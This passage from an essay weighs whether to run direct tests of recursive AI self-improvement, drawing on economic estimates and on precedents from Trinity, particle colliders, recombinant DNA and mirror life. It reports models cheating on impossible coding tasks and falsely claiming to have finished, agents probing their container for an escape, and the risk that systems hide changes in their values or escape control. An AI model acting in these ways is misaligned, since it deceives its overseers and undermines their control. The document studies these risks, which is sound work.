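News of a success could alone change what others do. Suppose a rival would have to spend 1 to attempt the same loop, would gain 5 if it worked, and thinks it has a 10% chance of working. Its expected return is 0.5, less than it would spend, so it doesn't try. Once it hears that somebody has succeeded, it might raise its estimate to 50%, which raises the expected return to 2.5. The first team would then have created the competition it might have used to justify its experiment.

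A convincing announcement could be dangerous even if the system it described never left the laboratory, because governments might react to it. Chan and colleagues warn that a country might use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and that this prospect could provoke its rivals to act first.

Keeping the result secret would help, but it would be awkward. Publishing a finding that gains grow is unsafe, but if laboratories published only findings that gains shrink, outsiders would come to think self-design was safer than it is. And if a laboratory that had reported its gain ratio after every generation suddenly stopped, everyone could guess that its gains had started to grow.

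Indirect tests have the same problem on a smaller scale, because someone with more computing power could copy a research method that compounds in a toy world. Before starting, a team should therefore decide who will see a positive result. The problem is milder for the other two assumptions. A team that found a reliable way to preserve values would want rivals to copy the method, although some might then feel safe enough to speed up.

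### Applying the argument to each assumption

Indirect evidence is most useful for judging whether improvement levels off. Economists describe this question with r, the returns to research effort. If doubling research effort doubles the efficiency of AI software, r is 1, and if efficiency quadruples, r is 2. Once AI does all the research, progress accelerates if r stays above 1.

Chan and colleagues cite Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r, which range from 1.2 to 1.9 for three fields of AI. If r stayed that high and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. But Ho and Whitfill also estimate that computing power accounts for about two thirds of the research effort. If AI workers multiplied while the supply of chips stayed the same, only the other third would grow, and r would effectively be 0.4 to 0.6. The same data can therefore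 support either continued acceleration or an acceleration that fades, depending on how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips.

Experiments with computing budgets could narrow this down without anyone closing the loop, so the claim that a direct test is necessary is weak here. The rest of the argument is strong. Estimates fall on both sides of 1, so nobody can put the chance of compounding near 0.1%, and this is the assumption for which a successful test would be most hazardous.

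The argument is strongest for the preservation of values. Indirect tests can reveal some kinds of drift. When Stroganov asked models to improve themselves, 99% of the prompts they wrote mentioned the user, averaged across models. When he asked them to make themselves happier, only 31% did. He had told them to focus on their own happiness and not the user's, so the drop isn't sinister, but it shows how easily a system can stop attending to its stated purpose when its task changes. Such experiments can't show whether a capable system would hide a change in its values. A large share of failures could therefore appear only in dangerous systems, and indirect tests would soon reach the limit of what they can reveal. A direct test would be most dangerous here, and good behaviour during it would prove little.

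Self-correction depends on whether a designer can find and repair its flaws, and on whether it would want to. Researchers can study the ability indirectly, and should use fairly strong systems to do so. Chen and colleagues' agents were good at repair when they had a list of faults and a score to improve. Without those, models can be poor judges of their own work, as Stroganov found. Whether a designer would want to correct itself depends on its values, so the case against testing this directly is the same as the case against directly testing whether values are preserved.

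### The case for building it anyway

Jeff Clune makes the opposing case in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*. He is a computer scientist who recently co-founded a company, Recursive Superintelligence, to work on self-improving AI. He is also one of Chan's co-authors, and he writes that he has lost sleep over the risks.

Clune begins with the suffering that superintelligence might end. Parents lose children to leukaemia, people watch their parents decline with Alzheimer's, and many lack clean water or healthy food. He thinks AI could cure all diseases and create great abundance, and that the benefits will outweigh the harm. For a child who is dying now, a ten-year delay forfeits the whole benefit rather than 2% of it. This is the best objection to the break-even arithmetic, which adds up benefits over centuries without showing who loses them. But even if waiting forfeited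 half of the total benefit, and the loss was still 999, the limit would be only 0.05%. To accept a 10% chance of disaster, even with the whole benefit at stake, Clune would have to think the disaster less than nine times as bad as the benefit is good.

Clune also believes that people will build self-improving AI whatever he does, so those who care about safety should be among the builders. Conitzer names Ricursive Intelligence, Mirendil and Discovery Loop as other new companies in the field. But even if somebody will eventually build it, it matters how soon they do so and how much they know by then. Each new company also makes Clune's prediction a little more likely to come true.

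Clune's third reason is that self-improving methods can make AI safer. He has worked on programs that automatically search for ways to make a model misbehave, so that developers can fix the problems. This is convincing, but the programs work without a fully autonomous loop, so it supports indirect tests better than direct ones. Clune promises that his company will put safety first and expand its safety work as the technology becomes more powerful, but he doesn't name a result that would make the company stop.

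### Letting AI do the alignment research

Many people who accept the risks hope that AI can speed up safety research as much as it speeds up everything else. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith describes a capability feedback loop, in which better AI produces still better AI, and a safety feedback loop, in which safe access to better AI improves people's ability to handle the next system. He thinks the worst scenarios are those in which the capability loop takes off while safety work still depends on slow, scarce human labor.

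Carlsmith's goal is an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Building one should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so anyone who could build the superintelligence could build the MVP first and then have its help. He also expects that an AI able to escape human control could do research at this level. If so, somebody would probably have suitable systems for at least a while before anyone lost control.

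Carlsmith would first automate the research that experiments or formal proofs can check, then use it to develop better ways of checking the rest, such as judgements about what a safety result implies. People could keep control by continuing to evaluate the work and stepping in when they found a problem.

Bowkis and colleagues think this could go wrong even if the AI researchers are not plotting anything. Under such a plan, each generation helps assess whether its successor is safe. In most sciences, later experiments expose earlier mistakes. Here, a mistaken assessment could put a misaligned system to work before anyone noticed, and that system would then help assess the next one.

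They also expect the mistakes to be unusually hard to spot. Training rewards work that looks right to human reviewers, so the errors that remain will tend to be those that reviewers miss. AIs doing research may also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to check for. For example, one might put "scheming" in the name of a test file and so tip off the model being tested. And because copies of one model share their training, a thousand of them may agree for the same bad reason. Current systems give some grounds for concern. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29% of the time.

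Conitzer calls total reliance on automated alignment a "Hail Mary", after the desperate long pass in American football. If people automate all alignment research, their last alignment work will be building the AI that does it, and he doubts they could do that well while they understand the dangers so poorly. He would still rather have automated alignment than nothing if somebody starts recursive self-improvement anyway. He has the impression that the people most enthusiastic about automated alignment don't feel at all ready for recursive self-improvement today.

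Chen and colleagues' results support the hope for the part of the work that is easy to check. Nobody has comparable results for the rest, which includes deciding whether a successor is safe to run. Carlsmith himself considers restraint on capability "extremely important", because even excellent AI researchers would need time to do the work. His plan therefore supports using today's systems for alignment work now, but it doesn't justify hurrying towards a direct test.

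### Keeping people in the loop

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) propose that developers build AI that is good at doing research with people, instead of AI that does research alone. People and AI would together choose problems, design experiments, analyse failures and work out what values the systems should have. Developers would measure these skills with new benchmarks and train for them, as they have done for coding. Weston and Foerster, who wrote the paper at Meta, argue that this would be faster and safer than autonomous self-improvement.

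The claim about safety is plausible, because people who take part in every step have more chances to notice when something goes wrong. The claim about speed is less certain. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from human researchers' ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and the human ideas made no difference to the results. But those problems had clear scores, and Weston and Foerster are mainly interested in finding new approaches to AI, where models may still need more help.

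Joint work would also only postpone the decision about a direct test. Weston and Foerster expect to end up with a superintelligence that can improve itself, and somebody would then have to decide whether to let it. They favour publishing results openly, with some limits to prevent harm, and those limits would have to cover any result that explained how to build a self-improving system.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the non-profit Future of Life Institute, opposes fully autonomous self-improvement outright. Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) quotes him as calling it "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity". He worries mainly about speed, because self-improvement gets faster as AI takes over more of the work from people. In the same article, John Thickstun of Cornell University is less alarmed. He says developers have for years used older models to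 help build newer ones, and that attempts to have AI train AI have brought small improvements but no great creative leaps. The two views are partly compatible, since Thickstun is describing work that people still direct and Aguirre objects to leaving people out.

A permanent rule against full autonomy removes the need to estimate p or find the danger level, but it also means permanently losing whatever only an autonomous loop could provide. In the illustrative arithmetic, that loss raises the limit back to 0.1%, which is still far below any probability of failure that today's evidence could justify.

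The rule would be hard to enforce at a company where human approval had become a formality. An inspector could check how often people reject or substantially change the system's proposals. If they almost never do, the system may be very good, or the loop may already be effectively autonomous.

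## How other sciences decided whether to run a dangerous test

Physicists and biologists have faced similar decisions. In 1945, physicists exploded the first atomic bomb after calculating that it wouldn't ignite the atmosphere. Physicists later started two particle colliders that some people feared would destroy the Earth. In the 1970s, biologists paused experiments that joined DNA from different species, then resumed them under strict containment. In 2024, a group of biologists advised against ever building a mirror-image bacterium. Each decision was made for a different kind of reason, and a team planning a self-design experiment would need at least one of these reasons.

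### Trinity and the burning atmosphere

Before the Trinity test of July 1945, physicists at Los Alamos considered whether the bomb's heat could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If fusion released enough energy to ignite the surrounding air, the reaction would spread through the whole atmosphere. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, the physicists knew by the time of the test that this was impossible, and Enrico Fermi was jokingly taking bets on whether the bomb would wipe out all life on Earth.

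Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the calculation in a Los Alamos report, LA-602, a year after the test. The reaction can spread only if each newly heated region gains more energy from fusion than it loses. Hot electrons cause most of the loss by giving off radiation, which escapes through the transparent air. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger, for example by treating every collision as a reaction. Losses still exceeded gains at every temperature. The margin was smallest at temperatures that only a bomb far larger than any then planned could produce.

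They acknowledged that the air might conceivably burn in a more complicated way than they had assumed, and they called further work "highly desirable" because their argument was complex and had little experimental support. In October 1945, Teller had told Fermi that the first test, in July, carried more risk than a hydrogen bomb would, because the physicists had been extrapolating further from known facts.

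The people who decided all worked inside a secret wartime project. The novelist Pearl Buck later reported that Arthur Compton, one of its leaders, would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, points out that LA-602 contains neither this figure nor any basis for deriving it. When Kent asked Hans Bethe, a leading Los Alamos physicist, about the number, Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. The physical argument was good, but the famous probability seems to have been unrelated to it.

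A similar calculation exists in theory for self-design. Burtsev's R works like the ratio of energy gained to energy lost in LA-602, because the process feeds itself if the value is above 1. But the Los Alamos physicists could assume the worst about their uncertain numbers and still stay below that threshold. Estimates of the returns to AI research already fall on both sides of it, so a team that did the same would conclude that self-design could run away. Even if R were below 1, the team still wouldn't know whether the system would keep its values.

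Physicists eventually worked out how far they had been from disaster. In 1979, two of them calculated that igniting the oceans would take a 20-million-megaton bomb and seawater with twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as it has. Nobody can give a similar estimate of how far today's AI systems are from the danger level.

The two experiments also have different purposes. A burning atmosphere would have been an accident, and the bomb worked without it. In a self-design experiment, researchers are looking for a process that feeds itself.

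### Colliders and cosmic rays

In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. Some people feared it would create a black hole, or tip empty space into a lower-energy state that would spread and destroy everything. Others worried about strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert ordinary matter into more of themselves. Frank Wilczek, a physicist, called a strangelet disaster "not plausible", but his comments brought a surge of media inquiries, according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016). Brookhaven's director then asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the dangers.

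The physicists' best evidence was that cosmic rays had not turned the Moon into strange matter. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, estimated that iron nuclei in cosmic rays had hit iron nuclei on the Moon's surface about 10²⁸ times, at energies at least as high as those of an older Brookhaven accelerator. *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008) adds that physicists had searched for strangelets, small lumps of strange matter, at that older machine and found none. Theory also suggested that more energetic collisions were less likely to produce strangelets, so the weaker machines had, if anything, been more dangerous.

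CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, commissioned a similar review for its Large Hadron Collider (LHC). Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* that cosmic rays at or above the LHC's energy had struck the Earth more than 3 × 10²² times. That is equivalent to running the LHC's whole planned programme about 100,000 times.

This argument had a gap, because the new particles a cosmic ray creates move very fast and might fly straight through the Earth, whereas a collider can create them almost at rest. Ellis and colleagues closed the gap by pointing to white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even a fast, uncharged black hole. If cosmic rays could make dangerous black holes, those stars would have disappeared long ago. Both colliders have since run for years without harming anything outside them.

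The laboratories that wanted to run the machines also chose the people who judged the risk. Four of the five people who wrote the 2008 LHC review worked at CERN. Kent found that the first version of the RHIC review had described an upper limit of about 1 in 10,000 on the chance of destroying the Earth as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After he criticised that claim, the reviewers withdrew it, relied on their theoretical arguments instead, and declined to say what level of risk would be acceptable. As far as Kent knew, Brookhaven never asked the government for a new authorisation. He wants acceptable risk limits to be agreed well before any such experiment, and he wants experts with no stake in the experiment to take part in the debate.

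Physicists could check a planned collider against cosmic rays, which cause natural collisions more powerful than the machine's own. AI researchers have no equivalent for self-design, because they can learn only from weaker systems. People are the only existing example of human-level intelligence, and they can't redesign their own brains. Physicists also had theoretical reasons to expect fewer strangelets at higher energies, whereas a more capable AI system has more ways to cause harm.

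### How far to trust a small number

Even a very good safety argument can contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is really the risk if the calculation is right. The full risk is

P(disaster) = P(disaster given a sound argument) × P(sound) + P(disaster given a flawed argument) × P(flawed)

In their example, a report estimates the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. There is one chance in a thousand that the report's argument is flawed and, if it is, one chance in a thousand of catastrophe. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. The table starts with their example and adds three invented ones.

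| Risk if the argument is sound | Chance the argument is flawed | Risk if it is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 20 | About 1 in 200 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 5 | 11 in 100 |

The correction makes a huge difference to a tiny estimate and hardly any to a large one.

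Flawed arguments are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that, if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted. In 1954, designers at Los Alamos predicted that a bomb called Castle Bravo would yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had left out what one form of lithium would contribute, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. One of the main strangelet calculations for RHIC took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of a mistake somewhere would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk.

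RHIC had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom's *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* identified a flaw in its safety argument. The argument had counted the Earth's survival as evidence that such catastrophes are rare. But even if they were common, anyone able to consider the question would live on a planet that had escaped them. Tegmark and Bostrom used the dates at which planets form to calculate that the risk is less than one in a trillion per year. A critic replied in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that this calculation also rests on a fundamental error.

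The same problem would affect an AI company that cited years of training runs without a catastrophe. Its record would be fair evidence about survivable failures but much weaker evidence about any that would kill everyone.

Ord and colleagues recommend making several independent arguments for safety, so that one can hold if another fails. Physicists had three such arguments about black holes at the LHC. Theory says that tiny black holes evaporate. If that is wrong, they should carry an electric charge, and the Earth and the Sun would have been stopping the ones made by cosmic rays for billions of years without being destroyed. If that is wrong too, the survival of dense stars still limits the danger. Ord and colleagues also suggest that one team argue for safety and another for danger, each criticising the other.

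A safety case for self-design could copy this structure, but its arguments would probably be less independent, because they could all miss a flaw that appears only in stronger systems. A mistake would also be more dangerous. If the collider argument had failed, a disaster would still have required very strange physics. A self-design experiment at the danger level has no comparable protection, so the table's third row uses an assumed 1 in 20 risk of disaster if the argument fails. The overall risk is then about 0.5%, five times the 0.1% limit in the earlier break-even example, even though the risk estimated in the argument itself was only 0.01%.

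*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that the probabilities of disaster people claim for AI are "very far from tiny". It therefore dismisses, in the case of AI, the objection that if tiny chances of disaster can forbid an experiment, they can forbid almost anything. The claimed probabilities come mostly from expert judgement, which is weaker evidence than cosmic-ray counts, but weak support for an estimate of 10% doesn't justify treating the risk as one in a billion.

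### Recombinant DNA and graded containment

In 1971, the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg told a summer school in Sicily how he was joining DNA from a monkey tumour virus to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. Berg recalls in *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* that about eighty people stayed up until midnight arguing about the hazards and the prospects. Biologists feared creating infectious DNA whose behaviour they couldn't predict. According to *Trust in Science*, they worried most about experiments with antibiotic resistance genes, bacterial toxins and cancer-causing viruses.

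At a 1973 meeting at Asilomar in California, Francis Black of Yale objected that safety precautions would leave fewer grants and delay progress against cancer. In remarks quoted in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, he said that researchers who believed in their mission should "accept some risk". Clune makes a similar case for building self-improving AI.

In 1974, Berg and other molecular biologists published a letter calling for a voluntary pause on some recombinant DNA experiments, which lasted less than a year. In 1975, a second Asilomar conference brought together scientists, lawyers, doctors and journalists. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* reports that they adopted two principles, that researchers should build containment into the design of every experiment and that its strength should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. They also agreed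 on four levels of physical containment and added biological barriers, such as bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Work resumed under these rules. Recombinant DNA is now an ordinary laboratory tool and has not caused the epidemics that people feared.

Self-design experiments with weak systems already have this kind of protection. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, ran in a sandbox. Researchers running a capability series could tighten containment as the systems approached a halt point. Removing a dangerous ability, such as the power to start training runs, is roughly like using a weakened bacterium.

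But unlike a weakened bacterium, which usually stays weak, an AI in a self-design loop changes with each generation, so containment that suited the first could be inadequate by the fifth. OpenAI's agents also studied their container for a way out in July 2026, which a microbe doesn't do. Matching containment to risk also requires an estimate of the risk, and such estimates are least reliable when a system is near human level.

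The pause would be harder to repeat with AI. Berg and his colleagues asked a fairly small community of researchers to hold back, whereas AI companies have committed billions of dollars to computing and have competitors a few months behind them.

### Mirror life and the safe substitute

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other like left and right hands. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed parts and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, and in December 2024 a group of 38 scientists argued against making one.

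In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) argue that immune systems might barely respond to a mirror bacterium, because they recognise many threats by the shape of their molecules. The viruses that normally kill bacteria couldn't infect it, and many predators might be unable to eat it. It could grow on nutrients that have no handedness, spread through many ecosystems and cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. They present this as a scenario they can't rule out.

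The scientists who assessed the risks of mirror bacteria considered containment and rejected it. Researchers could make the bacterium dependent on a chemical that doesn't exist in nature, but it might evolve to survive without the chemical, and accidents happen even in high-security laboratories. Once somebody had built a safe version, others could copy the method, and removing the safeguards would be comparatively easy. Drugs and resistant crops could protect only some of what was at risk. The scientists therefore recommend that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence shows that they wouldn't be extraordinarily dangerous. They also want to block some of the earlier steps, such as making a complete mirror genome.

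This is close to the four-premise argument against direct tests, and some of the people who accepted it had wanted to build the organism. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* reports that some of the authors had received a three-million-dollar American grant in 2019 to design and build mirror cells. A safe substitute made the decision bearable. Mirror molecules may be useful as long-lasting drugs, and chemists can make them without a living mirror cell. Researchers can also test the main danger indirectly by studying how immune systems respond to individual mirror molecules.

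Since then, researchers, funders and policymakers have signed a joint statement against creating mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. Think Global Health published a call to turn this restraint into lasting policy. *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language news report by KZ24, says that in 2026 the United Nations Secretary-General's scientific advisers warned that mirror life could have catastrophic consequences, RAND proposed a strategy for preventing anyone from creating it, and specialists met in Singapore on 28 September. The report also mentions a doubt raised by British scientific advisers, that a mirror bacterium's reversed structure might make it worse at infecting ordinary cells.

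So far, the result is mostly advice. Ireland (2026), in *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea*, reports that preventing mirror life is proving harder than one might expect, even though the experts he cites see it as a real threat. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* calls for global rules and checks on orders of synthetic DNA and RNA, but would still allow work on useful mirror molecules.

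AI research directed by people could partly replace self-design and would preserve many of its benefits, just as mirror molecules would preserve many of the benefits of mirror bacteria. But Adamala and colleagues considered the foreseeable benefits of a mirror bacterium limited, whereas supporters of self-improving AI, such as Clune, expect enormous ones. If those supporters are right, and human-directed research couldn't achieve the same things, giving up self-design would mean losing more.

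The line is also harder to draw for AI self-design than for mirror life. A living mirror cell is a definite object that somebody would have to build on purpose, through a series of difficult and expensive steps, whereas a company can reach full self-design by handing one more decision to a system it already uses. There is also less time to draw the line. The biologists gave their advice when they thought mirror life was at least ten years away, while OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.
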